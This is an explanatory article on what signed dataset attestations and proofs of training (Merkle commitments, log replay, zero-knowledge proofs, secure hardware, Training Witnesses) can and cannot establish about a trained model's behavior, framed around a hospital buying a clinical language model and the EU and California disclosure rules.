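# What a Dataset Attestation Can and Cannot Guarantee About a Trained Model's Behavior

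## What a dataset attestation says

A dataset attestation is a claim about the data used to train a machine-learning model, together with evidence that someone other than the trainer can check. The claim might be that training included a certain file, excluded another, or used only one declared collection. The evidence might be a digital signature, a mathematical proof or a report from tamper-resistant hardware. Makers of ordinary software already publish signed statements of this kind so that customers can confirm who built a program and from which components. The practice is young for AI models, and it raises the question of how much anyone can conclude about a model's behavior from facts about its training data.

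Suppose a hospital is considering a language model for drafting clinical notes. The vendor supplies a signed statement that it trained the model only on dataset D. The hospital wants to know four things about the model itself.

- Backdoors: does a particular signal in the input, called the trigger, switch on behavior that otherwise never appears?
- Memorization: has the model stored particular training items, such as one patient's record, so that it can reproduce them or treats them differently from other text?
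- Capabilities: which tasks can the model perform, including tasks that nobody meant it to learn?
- Values: which aims and preferences show in the model's behavior when its instructions leave the choice open?

All four concern the model's behavior, but the signed statement only describes its training data. How much the statement helps depends first on exactly what it claims, and the claim that a model was trained "only on dataset D" is vaguer than it sounds.

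### From data to weights

A language model is a fixed computation with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights or parameters. Given some text, it outputs a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Before training, the weights are usually random and the predictions are useless. The training software takes a small batch of text from the dataset and computes the loss, a number that is high when the model gave low probability to the tokens that followed. It uses calculus to find which direction to move each weight to lower the loss, moves each weight slightly in that direction, and takes the next batch.

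In its simplest form the rule is θᵢ₊₁ = θᵢ − η·gᵢ, where θᵢ stands for all the weights after i steps, gᵢ for the gradient of the loss on batch dᵢ, and η for the step size. Real training software also keeps a running memory of past gradients, the optimizer state sᵢ. Liu and Sharma (2026), whose *Training Witnesses* is a system for recording training runs, therefore write one step as (θᵢ₊₁, sᵢ₊₁) = f(θᵢ, sᵢ, dᵢ). Training applies f many thousands of times, so the finished weights depend not only on the data but also on the starting weights, the update rule f, the order of the batches and the seed, the number that fixes the random choices.

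A record also leaves no label in the weights, only tiny adjustments mixed with those from every other record. In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) judge it extremely challenging to verify even a general description of a dataset by observing only the trained model. The evidence has to come from elsewhere, and much of it comes from cryptography.

### Hashes, commitments, Merkle trees and signatures

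Take a dataset of four records:

1. Aspirin can irritate the stomach.
2. Insulin lowers blood sugar.
3. Penicillin can cause an allergic reaction.
4. Warfarin interacts with many drugs.

A cryptographic hash function H turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. The same file always gives the same string, and changing a single letter gives an unrelated one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same hash under a sound modern function. Anyone who has the hash of record 3 can therefore check later whether a file is identical to the original record.

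Publishing a hash of the whole dataset commits the trainer to that data, because swapping in different data would produce a mismatch. But a bare hash can leak information. An outsider who suspects that the dataset holds a certain short patient record can hash the guess and compare the result with the published hash. Trainers who want secrecy add a random string to the data before hashing and reveal the string only when they open the commitment.

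A Merkle tree lets the trainer open a commitment one record at a time. The trainer hashes each record to get h₁, h₂, h₃ and h₄, then hashes the pairs to get h₁₂ = H(h₁, h₂) and h₃₄ = H(h₃, h₄), and finally hashes those two results to get the root R = H(h₁₂, h₃₄), which is the commitment. To show that record 3 belongs to the dataset, the trainer provides record 3, h₄ and h₁₂. The verifier computes h₃, then h₃₄, then the root, and compares it with R, without reading the other records. For a billion records, the proof needs only about thirty hashes. Proving that a record is absent is harder. If the leaves are sorted by hash, the trainer can show two neighboring leaves between which the missing record's hash would fall, but the verifier also needs reason to believe that the whole tree is sorted.

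The trainer can attach their name to R with a digital signature, which they create using a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly that value. This check doesn't test whether the accompanying statement is true, so the signature can be valid even if the dataset is poisoned.

*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025), a framework from Intel Labs, combines these parts for whole models. It hashes every dataset and model that enters or leaves a stage of development and signs a record of that stage. Each output's record includes the hashes of its inputs' records, so a verifier can trace the deployed model back to the data. Atlas keeps the records in an append-only log built as a Merkle tree. In preliminary tests on fine-tuning (further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset), it added less than 8% overhead to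 training. Its guarantees depend on trust in the log's operator and on the assumption that the hardware and cryptography have no known flaws.

### Six different claims

In this section, D is the dataset the trainer has committed to, and T is everything the training software fed into any weight update between the starting weights and the finished model. People use "attestation" for at least six claims about D and T.

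| Claim | Exact content | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | The file D has the same bytes now as when the signer signed it | A fresh hash of the file that differs from the signed hash |
| Origin | A named party produced or approved D | A signature that fails under that party's public key, or proof that someone else used the key |
| Inclusion | Item x is in T | A complete, checkable record of the run in which x never appears |
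| Exclusion | Item x is not in T | One training batch that contains x |
| Completeness | Everything in T is also in D | One item in a batch that is not in D, or one weight update that no declared batch explains |
| Distributional | A statistic of D, such as the share of records from women, lies in a stated range | A recount on the committed data that gives a value outside the range |

Integrity and origin are claims about a file. A verifier can confirm both before any model exists, and neither implies that anyone trained on the file. A buyer may still care a good deal about origin. *ZKPROV* (2025) presents a scheme that lets a trainer prove it used a dataset authenticated by an authority, without revealing the contents. It criticizes earlier training proofs because they tie a model to a committed dataset without showing whether anyone had authorized that dataset.

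The Merkle proof for record 3 shows that the record is in D, but not that the trainer used D to train the model. Showing that requires a proof of training. Liu and Sharma record a hash of each batch alongside a fingerprint of the weights before and after the update. Their verifier can then check three claims about the training run: inclusion (a sample was used), exclusion (a sample was not used) and completeness (the run contains no undeclared updates).

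Completeness is the strongest of these claims, because a verifier who accepts it can also accept an exclusion claim for every item outside D. Even a thousand separate exclusion claims cover only the items they name. Completeness is also the hardest claim to check from outside. Shen and colleagues distinguish precision (whether the trainer used the disclosed data) from recall (whether the trainer disclosed all the data). An auditor can test precision item by item, but testing recall is very difficult because the auditor doesn't know which undisclosed items to look for.

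### Where the definitions strain

The hospital might ask the vendor to exclude a withdrawn treatment guideline. The vendor proves that no item in T has the guideline's hash. If D contains a copy with one comma moved, the proof is still correct, but the exclusion claim is literally true and worthless. The proof would also miss a paraphrase or a translation. Shen and colleagues call membership in a dataset "an inherently fuzzy concept" and note that hashes cannot handle the fuzziness. Searching for shared strings of words works somewhat better, but inspectors usually want to find text with the same meaning, not just the same wording. Shen and colleagues suspect that cryptographic methods may mainly suit the parts of a disclosure that have one fixed form, such as metadata and timestamps.

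That seems too pessimistic for completeness claims. Checking one means comparing T with the committed D byte for byte, which requires no notion of similarity. If the vendor gives an auditor access to D, the auditor can search it using any rule that fits the purpose, including one that finds paraphrases. The difficulty applies to exclusion claims that a trainer makes one document at a time while keeping D private. A usable exclusion claim has to specify its matching rule and its unit (a document, a paragraph, or a sequence of tokens).

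Text written by another model causes a different problem. The vendor may have built D by having a rival's model write several million question-and-answer pairs. The integrity, completeness and distributional claims can all hold for D, and even the origin claim holds in a sense, since the vendor did produce the file. But the rival's training data, which the hospital knows nothing about, shaped every line. The six claims cover the items used in training but not the data behind the model that wrote them, unless the origin claim names that model and links to an attestation for it.

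The most common gap is probably in the starting weights. Most vendors of hospital software would fine-tune a language model that somebody else had trained rather than train one from random weights. The vendor may have used only records from D in every update, so that T lies inside D as the table requires, even though most of what the model can do comes from the earlier developer's data. The verifier in Liu and Sharma's protocol receives the starting weights in full, and the certificate covers only the training that follows. A completeness claim must therefore also state that the starting weights were either random, drawn from a declared seed, or those of a named model with its own attestation. Taken literally, "only on dataset D" means that they were random.

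### Attesting a proportion

A distributional claim is useful when the trainer cannot show anyone the data, as with medical records. *Attesting Distributional Properties of Training Data for Machine Learning* (Duddu, Das and colleagues, 2023) presents three ways for a trainer to convince a regulator or a buyer that, for instance, women make up a required share of the records.

In the method that takes the least computation, the verifier examines the model itself. The verifier first trains many models, a thousand in the timing test, on its own data with known proportions. It then trains a classifier to recognize, from a model's first layer of weights, whether the model's training data had the required proportion. This works when the required proportion is extreme. With census data containing no women or only women, and the rate of wrongful acceptance set at 5%, the classifier accepted every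 honest trainer. When the required share was one half, it accepted only 13% of them, even though the test counted anything from 40% to 60% as a match. Dishonest trainers could also alter a model to pass. Retraining the classifier on altered models cut wrongful acceptances to zero on a dataset of paper citations, but on census data they remained as high as 35% for some proportions.

Instead of inference, the second method uses joint computation by two servers under separate control. The trainer splits the data into two shares, each of which looks random by itself, and sends one to each server. The servers jointly count the proportion and repeat the training without either one seeing the data. As long as they follow the protocol and do not collude, the method makes no errors. Counting the proportion required about 0.01 gigabytes of traffic between the servers. Repeating the training took between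 1,081 and 2,110 seconds and between 229 and 1,438 gigabytes of traffic, even for tiny networks such as the one for the census data, which had three hidden layers of 32, 16 and 8 units. Almost all the overhead therefore comes from tying the data to the model rather than from checking the property.

Duddu and colleagues therefore recommend a hybrid, in which the verifier runs the test that needs less computation on everyone and keeps the cryptographic one for appeals or random spot-checks. A later design, ZkAudit, reuses one computationally demanding proof across many questions. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes how the trainer commits to the dataset and the weights and proves once that training on that dataset produced those weights. Auditors can then ask for the value of any function of the committed dataset and weights, such as a proportion.

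The hospital cannot determine from a proportion alone whether the model is biased. A trainer can correct for a lopsided dataset by giving extra weight to records from a small group, and other training choices can undo the benefit of a balanced dataset. Shen and colleagues conclude that a representative dataset is neither necessary nor sufficient for an unbiased model.

### Who wants these claims

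Buyers want attestations because they increasingly assemble products from other people's models and datasets. In *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) propose that a company check every outside model before using it. The supplier signs a list covering the datasets and how the trainer sampled from them, the training code, the software environment, the main settings including the seed, the hardware, and the logs. The signature binds the list to a hash of the model file, so nobody can reuse the list for a different model. If the evidence is missing or fails the check, the company quarantines or blocks the model. Tan and colleagues have not yet tested the proposal, and they say that integrity checks alone cannot rule out backdoors. In *Atlas*, Spoczynski and colleagues likewise expect model users, as well as vendors and regulators, to act as verifiers, checking, for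 example, whether anyone modified the data and whether a contractor followed the specified training procedure.

The European Union's AI Act sets a looser requirement, that providers of general-purpose models publish a summary of their training content. According to the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), the summary is meant to help copyright holders and people whose personal data is involved enforce their rights, let downstream developers judge how diverse the data is, and support research and competition. The required content is modest compared with these aims. Providers name the large public datasets they used and list the top 10% of internet domains by amount of content scraped. They report the amount of text by ticking one of three ranges, the middle of which runs from one billion to ten trillion tokens. They do not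 have to report the mix of sources.

The template has specific rules for the hard cases above. A provider that trained on another model's output must name that model if it is on the market. If that model is not on the market, the provider must describe it, including its training data where necessary, partly to prevent anyone from using synthetic text to avoid the other disclosures. A company that modifies an existing model reports only the data it added and points to the original model's summary.

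California's law, AB 2013, took effect in January 2026. AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024), an entry in an online collection of AI laws, lists twelve items for developers of generative AI to post. They include the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points (which can be a general range), and whether the data contains copyrighted material or personal information. For synthetic data, a developer only has to disclose whether it used any.

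Shen and colleagues compare the goals of such laws with the disclosures that would achieve them, and call the difference a specification gap. Someone who wants to know whether a company trained on their personal data or their novel needs an answer about that particular item, which this report calls an inclusion or exclusion claim. As of January 2026, Shen and colleagues found no policy that required one. Judging whether a dataset represents the population requires the whole dataset or a large random sample of it, and the public summaries provide neither. The European template recommends, but does not require, that providers tell rightsholders on request whether they scraped a given domain.

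After industry objections, legislators loosened the wording of AB 2013 from "a description" of the datasets to "a high-level summary" and from exact counts to ranges. OpenAI and Google responded to the law with brief, general statements. Anthropic gave the most detail, but Shen and colleagues judged it still too little to protect anyone's personal data or copyright.

Neither law makes the summaries checkable in the way that a signed hash is. In August 2026, the EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce the duty to publish, as Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reported. It can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The lawyer Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates its first formal requests to 24 August. But the European Commission's notice rules out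 checks on whether a provider used a specific work. AB 2013 names no enforcing agency, and Shen and colleagues expect it to be enforced through a general consumer statute with penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. The law's future is also uncertain because xAI, the developer of the Grok models, has challenged it in court. A federal appeals court heard the company on 18 November and had published no decision ten days later, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026).

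AB 2013 covers systems for use by "members of the public" and expressly excludes a hospital's medical staff from that phrase. A vendor whose model serves only clinicians appears not to have to disclose anything under the statute, so the hospital would have to write the attestation it wants into the purchase contract.

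## Proving that the declared data produced the weights

Suppose the hospital puts its demand into the contract and the vendor delivers two files, a signed Merkle root for dataset D and the model's weights. Nothing in these files links the weights to D. Linking them requires a proof of training, which is evidence that training on D, from stated starting weights and by a stated procedure, produces these weights.

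The most direct test is to repeat the training and compare the weights. A government that did this for every model would need as much computing power as all the AI developers combined, according to *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023). Honest trainers would also fail the test, because two runs of the same program on the same data usually end with slightly different weights. Practical methods therefore check a sample of the run or require the trainer to produce evidence during training. These methods differ in the resources they require, whom the verifier has to trust, and how much undeclared data could go undetected.

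### Replaying a log

Jia and colleagues introduced Proof-of-Learning in 2021 to answer a different question, namely who had done the work of training a model. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) describes how it works. The trainer keeps a log of checkpoints (saved copies of the weights), the batches used between them and the settings of the update rule. The verifier loads one checkpoint, repeats the logged step on the logged batch, and measures the distance between the result and the next checkpoint in the log. The step passes if the distance is below a set tolerance. The log is evidence of who did the training because a thief who stole only the finished weights would struggle to invent one.

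A trainer who lies about data can deceive a verifier more easily than a model thief can, because the trainer has the true log and can edit it. Choi and colleagues therefore set a harder problem, Proof-of-Training-Data, in which the verifier must catch any dishonest trainer with a feasible amount of computing power, even one who uses more of it on the lie than on the training. The verifier receives the data, code and checkpoints, so the trainer has to trust the verifier to keep them secret.

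Their protocol begins with the seed. The trainer hashes every record, joins the hashes end to end, appends a short random number r, and hashes the result:

s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ r)

The seed s determines both the random starting weights and the order of the records. Changing any record produces a completely different order, so a trainer who declares a different dataset after the run has to explain why the checkpoints follow the wrong order. Deriving both from s also stops the trainer from choosing convenient starting weights or ordering the records to influence the trained model.

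The verifier then tests whether the checkpoints follow the declared order. This test works because models briefly overfit to data they have just seen. For a record d and a checkpoint W, Choi and colleagues define M(d, W) as the average loss on held-out text minus the loss on d. Suppose the log puts the penicillin record between checkpoints 6 and 7, and the average held-out loss stays at 3.0. If the loss on the record is 3.0 at checkpoint 6, 2.7 at checkpoint 7 and 2.9 at checkpoint 10, then M rises from 0 to 0.3 and later falls to 0.1. The jump at checkpoint 7 fits the log. Single records are noisy, so the verifier averages M over about 1% of the records in each stretch of training. If a stretch shows no jump, the trainer probably made up the checkpoints for that stretch.

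The verifier retrains the stretches that look suspicious, for example because the weights moved unusually far. It then compares the gap between the two results with the distance the weights traveled.

Choi and colleagues tried these methods on a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model that they trained on 8.8 billion tokens, and on published checkpoints of Pythia models with up to one billion parameters. The new tests used 1.3% as much computation as the original training, not counting any retraining. They detected logs that spliced two runs together and logs with invented intermediate checkpoints, and they gave a fairly tight upper limit on the share of declared records that a trainer had skipped.

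The method is weakest against undeclared additions, because the verifier cannot run the overfitting test on records it doesn't know about. When Choi and colleagues secretly added 5% of computer code to one stretch of training, the weights moved noticeably further than usual, and retraining confirmed the addition. But they say that a modest addition to a few stretches would escape detection, and that the method cannot yet detect copyright violations or inserted backdoors. The method therefore supports inclusion claims much better than the completeness claim the hospital asked for. It also doesn't work for reinforcement learning, where the model generates its training data as it goes, so the trainer has no finished dataset to hash in advance.

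### Why a replay rarely matches exactly

Computers store weights as floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits and round off the rest. This rounding means the order of addition can affect the sum. Suppose a machine keeps three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. Working from left to right, it rounds 100 + 0.4 to 100, and adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

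A gradient is a sum of many terms, which a graphics processor (GPU) splits among thousands of small units. The software often tests several ways of splitting the work and picks the fastest, a practice called auto-tuning. The choice can vary between runs, which changes the order of the additions.

Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, measured the effect on four small networks, the largest with 5.7 million parameters. They recomputed each training step ten times and recorded the largest distance from the original. For a network that recognizes handwritten digits, the error was about 10⁻⁸ on the same type of GPU and 10⁻⁷ between two different types. Training partly in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format, made errors up to a thousand times larger. With auto-tuning off, the error was exactly zero on the same hardware but 10⁻⁶ across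 the two GPU types, which was larger than with auto-tuning on.

This makes the tolerance hard to set. A verifier might measure the noise on its own GPU, set the tolerance at 10⁻⁸, and reject an honest trainer who used another type of GPU. A looser tolerance could let a different batch pass. Suliman and colleagues report that Baluta and colleagues would accept no error, because the same seeds, software and hardware must give the same result. Suliman and colleagues think this is reasonable for high-stakes uses such as medical models but unrealistic as a general rule, since a verifier often lacks the original hardware.

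Exact repetition also slows training. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) reports an overhead of 1.6% to 8.2% of training time for a seven-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs. With exact repetition, one common way of splitting a larger model across chips loses 64% to 89% of its communication bandwidth.

### Data forging

The tolerance makes it possible to falsify the training log. Each training step moves the weights by the average gradient of a batch, and different batches can have nearly the same average. Suppose the vendor trained on the withdrawn treatment guideline and wants to deny it. For every logged batch that contains the guideline, the vendor finds a batch without it that has almost the same average gradient and substitutes that one in the log, leaving the checkpoints unchanged. A verifier who replays the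 altered log gets close enough to each checkpoint to accept it, but the weights still reflect whatever the model learned from the guideline.

Thudi and colleagues call this forging. They say that dataset D′ forges D with error ε if the trainer can take any true log from D, replace its batches with ones from D′, and still reproduce every checkpoint to within ε. As Suliman and colleagues summarize the main theorem, if both datasets come from the same source, the chance that a suitable replacement exists approaches 1 as the batches grow. This happens because the averages of two large samples from one source are almost equal. Thudi and colleagues conclude that no sequence of checkpoints can prove by itself that a record was absent. The verifier has to examine the process that chose the data.

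Later work found forgery harder in practice. Suliman and colleagues compared the errors of known forging methods with ordinary hardware noise. When the forger had to replace a whole batch, the errors were at least 10,000 times the largest noise with 32-bit or standard 16-bit numbers, and about 100 times with bfloat16. A verifier who had measured the noise would notice either error. The gap was smallest when the forger replaced one record in a hundred under bfloat16, where the error was about as large as the noise, or ten times larger.

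Even this case isn't easy for the forger, who must replace the record in every pass through the data. Replacement works well once the model predicts the record accurately, because the record's gradient is then tiny. Early in training the gradient is large, and the forger finds no substitute with a matching gradient.

An exact forgery, with no error, looks harder still. For simple networks, Suliman and colleagues reduce the problem to a system of linear equations, which may have infinitely many solutions. The forger needs one that is also a valid record, with whole-number pixel values and a proper label, and the team conjectures that finding one may be computationally infeasible even for very simple models. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) supports this view with a proof that random sampling almost never finds a forging record unless someone engineers the data. *zkUnlearner* (2025) proposes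 defenses against two known ways of searching for replacements.

These results weaken the argument of Thudi and colleagues but do not refute it. Developers commonly train large language models in bfloat16 with very large batches. The GPT-2 run that Choi and colleagues used had 491,520 tokens in each batch, so a 500-token patient note would make up about a thousandth of a batch. Forgery came closest to succeeding under similar conditions, and the forgery experiments only tested networks of up to a few million parameters.

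For an exclusion claim, when the trainer makes the commitment probably matters more than how good forgery methods are. If the trainer produces a log only after someone asks about the guideline, the verifier depends on a tight tolerance and on forgers not improving. If the trainer published the root of D and the seed before the first step, it can no longer choose which records go in a batch. Choi and colleagues say this rules out the known forgeries. Undeclared data could then move the weights by no more than the tolerance at any step that passes a check, although small shifts in one direction could add up over 18,000 steps.

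### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. To prove a training step, the trainer commits to the data and the weights and rewrites the calculation as a long list of equations between whole numbers. The trainer then produces a short certificate showing that the committed values satisfy all the equations. Random checks on the algebra make a false certificate overwhelmingly likely to fail. The hospital could verify the result without seeing the data or the weights, and would have to trust only the cryptography and the translation into equations. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes that the verifier still generally learns the training procedure.

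*Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) explains that existing protocols prove the final model came out of the whole iterative training process, starting from the committed data and a random seed. Such a proof would supply the link that is missing between the hospital's two files.

The problem is the time it takes to generate a proof. *zkDL* (2023) presented the first zero-knowledge proof for training deep networks, which, according to Liu and Sharma, takes under a second per update at ten million parameters. Kaizen followed in 2024, and *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* says its main improvement was in combining the proofs of many steps. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kaizen takes 882 seconds per step for an image network with 10.1 million parameters. At that rate, proving the 18,000 steps of the GPT-2 run would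 take about six months, and this estimate doesn't account for GPT-2 having twelve times as many parameters.

Fine-tuning is more promising, because a trainer can freeze the large model and adjust only a small set of added weights called an adapter. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a proof for this case that fails if the trainer swaps in a record from outside the permitted data, skips or reorders updates, or changes the settings. The guarantee allows a tolerance for rounding. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that another system, VeriLoRA, proves one fine-tuning step on a 13-billion-parameter model in about 250 seconds. A thousand steps would take roughly three days, which the hospital's vendor might well accept. The proof would not cover how the frozen model was produced.

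The name *zkLLMPoT* stands for a zero-knowledge proof of training for large language models, but the system lets a trainer prove what loss the finished weights achieve on text that an auditor chooses after the trainer has committed to those weights. Liang and colleagues state that their proof leaves out the training steps, unlike earlier proofs that a model came from a declared algorithm and dataset, so the computation it requires doesn't grow with the length of training. They report 41 to 59 seconds for models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for 13 billion, though they got these figures by adding up separate benchmarks of the main operations instead of timing a complete proof. A vendor could obtain the same certificate whether it had trained on D or on anything else, so the certificate can be useful as a private test result but doesn't attest to a dataset.

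Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues aim to prove the full claim for the largest models. They object that earlier proofs approximate floating-point numbers with whole numbers, so they certify a slightly different calculation from the one the GPUs performed. In their design, the trainer first publishes a commitment to the architecture, the dataset and the starting weights. During training, the trainer hashes six intermediate results per layer at every step, and devices on the network cables hash the traffic between machines, which makes it harder to invent results later. An auditor then picks a step at random. The trainer reruns it and proves that randomly chosen entries of the result follow from the inputs under the GPU's rounding rules.

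A check of 4,605 entries has a probability of about 10⁻²⁰ of missing a false result that is wrong in 1% of its entries. But if only one entry in 10,000 is wrong, the same check misses it about 63% of the time.

The estimated overhead is 2% to 10% for a model with 405 billion parameters, but nobody has built the system. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list thirteen open problems and expect a deployable prototype to take about three years. They consider the riskiest problem to be proving backpropagation (the calculation that produces the gradients) for a model with at least a million parameters, which they say nobody has done. Kaizen's result for a model with 10.1 million parameters seems to contradict this, unless their claim is about proving the GPU's actual floating-point arithmetic. Their design also omits reinforcement learning and mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their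 weights for each token, though they acknowledge that both are increasingly important at the frontier.

### Secure hardware

A verifier can also avoid most of the mathematics by trusting a chip. Some processors can run a program in a protected area that the machine's owner cannot read or alter. The chip hashes the program it has loaded and signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer built in. If the program hashes dataset D as it reads it and the weights as it writes them, the signed report links the two. Nobody repeats the calculation, so the verifier needs no numerical tolerance. Atlas, described above, relies on hardware of this kind, and its figure of under 8% gives a rough idea of the overhead.

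The verifier has to believe that the manufacturer guards its keys, that the chip has no exploitable flaw and that nobody has physically tampered with it. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider this a serious obstacle for international agreements, because a handful of firms make the chips and a rival state has little reason to trust them. They expect purpose-built verification chips to take six to ten years. This is less of a problem for a hospital, which already trusts the same few manufacturers with its patients' records.

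Other proposals involve monitoring the cables instead of the processor. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes committing to all the information that enters or leaves a data center. This would help with completeness claims, because undeclared data has to enter the data center, but it wouldn't cover data that was inside before the recording began. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk, describes a design that would combine network taps with small trusted devices that hash and compare the traffic. Inspectors would rerun random samples of the committed records on isolated machines, with zero-knowledge proofs as a backup if they mature.

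### Replay with fingerprints

Liu and Sharma designed Training Witnesses to keep the strength of replay without making the trainer store every checkpoint or the verifier own a GPU cluster. A trusted program runs next to the training software and handles each update in four stages:

1. Before the update, it records a hash of the batch and short fingerprints of the weights and the optimizer state.
2. After the update, it records fingerprints of the new weights and state.
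3. It draws a random number that depends on everything recorded so far. With probability p, it replays the declared update from the saved inputs and compares the results.
4. It signs the record, links it to the previous one with a hash, and retires the signing key.

The trainer must commit to a result before learning whether it will be checked. The replay runs on the trainer's own hardware, which avoids most of the noise between different types of GPU. The verifier later checks the chain of records, which requires only a single processor core.

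To make the fingerprint, the program multiplies each weight matrix by a fixed random matrix with far fewer columns and hashes the product. For example, a row of 1,000 weights might be reduced to ten random combinations of them. Only a change to at least eleven weights in the row can leave all ten combinations the same, so changing just a few weights always changes the fingerprint.

Liu and Sharma tested the system on language models of 100 million to two billion parameters, with 1% of updates checked. At the largest size, training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. When they swapped, added or removed training sequences evenly over the run, the system detected the change almost every time at levels that other researchers have found sufficient for poisoning.

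The paper proves two theorems, completeness and soundness. Completeness here means that the verifier accepts an honest trainer with probability 1, provided that every update follows the declared rule and the final weights appear in the record. Soundness limits the probability that the verifier accepts a dishonest trainer. If at least k updates are false, that probability has an upper bound that shrinks as k grows. If all the updates are true but the trainer delivers weights that never appeared in the record, the probability is negligible.

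As an example of the first bound, if the program checks each step with probability p and a check always exposes a false step, then k false steps all go undetected with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. At p = 1%, a single false step goes undetected 99% of the time, 250 about 8% of the time, and 459 about 1% of the time. Sampling is therefore good at catching widespread cheating but poor at catching a trainer who fits all the undeclared records into one batch. The trainer can't keep restarting until the checks miss the false steps, because each run gets a single-use number and an abandoned run counts as a failure.

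The bound that Liu and Sharma prove is far weaker, because it has to cover false updates that leave the fingerprint unchanged. The replay can then catch such an update only by comparing one randomly chosen weight. If a hidden change must alter at least g of the model's N weights, that comparison detects it with probability at least g/N, so all k false steps escape with probability up to (1 − p·g/N)ᵏ. With g = 11, as in the example above, and N = 2 billion, the theorem allows even 250 false steps to escape more than 99.9999% of the time, which is practically no protection against a trainer who can hide changes from the fingerprint.

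The evidence that trainers can't do this is experimental. The fingerprint's random matrix is public, so Liu and Sharma used an optimizer to search a model with 100 million parameters for hidden changes that would alter its output on chosen text. The optimizer could not make a meaningful change without also disturbing the model's output on ordinary training text. This is encouraging, but it was one search on one small model, and a better search might succeed.

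### What a sound proof still assumes

Even if one of these methods works perfectly and gives the hospital a valid proof that training on D produced the weights, the proof still depends on where the initial weights came from. Choi and colleagues derive them from the seed, which establishes their origin for a model trained from scratch. Liu and Sharma leave them uncertified so that their system can also cover fine-tuning. They assume that a trainer cannot hide much in weights that the verifier can inspect. That assumption is hard to accept for a large pretrained model, because its weights reveal little about its training data.

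A trainer could also hide data in the update rule, because the rule is a program. A proof that every step followed the declared rule would not rule this out. In the extreme case, the trainer could build an entire undeclared dataset into the program and train on it while feeding in declared batches. Training Witnesses measures the size of the compiled program to prevent this. It also lets the trainer keep the rule secret and publish only its hash. A verifier who never sees the rule knows that the trainer applied the same one throughout, but not that it was an ordinary one, so the hospital would want an auditor to read it.

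The soundness proof for Witnesses assumes that the trusted program runs as intended. A zero-knowledge system could establish this with more computation, but the fast version assumes instead that obfuscation will protect the program. The program runs on the trainer's machine, and its code is scrambled in a way meant to keep the trainer from altering it or extracting its keys. Liu and Sharma asked an AI agent, Kimi K3, to produce a false certificate that would pass, and it had not succeeded after eight hours. They don't present this as a full security audit. A trainer with a strong motive could spend far more effort, so the hospital should treat the fast version as a deterrent and not as a cryptographic proof.

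Finally, the weights the hospital uses must be the ones in the proof. Vendors often round weights to a lower precision before release, or fine-tune the model again after complaints, and either changes the file's hash. The vendor can attest to each change as a further step. If the hospital reaches the model over the internet, it cannot hash the weights because it never holds them, so it would need a separate proof that the committed model produced the answers it receives. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) calls this verifiable inference and reports that recent systems can prove an entire generated answer at once, instead of starting again for every token.

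## What would count as a guarantee about behavior

Suppose the hospital has a flawless proof that training on D, from known starting weights, produced the model it runs. Whether the hospital can use this proof to answer any of its four questions depends on the kind of guarantee it wants. People use "guarantee" to mean at least four different promises.

- For every input: no prompt of any kind makes the model recommend a lethal dose. The question about backdoors needs a promise of this form, because a backdoor shows only on the rare inputs that contain its trigger.
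- On average over a stated distribution: on notes drawn at random from this hospital's wards, the model's summary is correct at least 98% of the time. Capability claims usually take this form. It allows any behavior at all on the other 2%.
- With a stated probability over training randomness: of the models that training on D could have produced with different seeds, at least 98% respect a patient's refusal of treatment. A developer who says that certain data instills certain values is claiming something like this.
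- Counterfactual: the model behaves as it would have if one patient's record had never been in D. This is the promise a patient worried about memorization would want, and a thoroughly bad model could keep it.

Confusing these promises can cause harm. If the model fails 2% of the time on average, the hospital gets a few wrong summaries every day, which the staff can learn to catch. But if 2% is the probability that randomness in training produces a defective model, there is a 2% chance that the hospital has bought one, and every copy on every ward would have the same defect.

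### The argument from data to behavior

Anyone who infers behavior from an attestation is relying on an argument with four lines:

1. The weights are A(D, w, r), where A is the training procedure, w the starting weights and r the seed.
2. D has property S.
3. Every run of A on data with property S yields a model with behavior B.
4. So this model has behavior B.

For the hospital, S might be "every record comes from a vetted medical source" and B might be "no trigger changes the model's advice". The argument is valid because the run that produced these weights was a run of A on data with property S, and the third line covers every such run.

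An attestation backed by a proof of training can establish the first two lines but not the third, the bridging premise. That premise is a general claim about what A does with a whole class of datasets, most of which nobody has trained on. *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues, 2020) makes the same point about a client who pays a company to train a model. A cryptographic proof can show the client that the company ran the computation as promised, but the model might still perform badly even if the data and the execution were both flawless.

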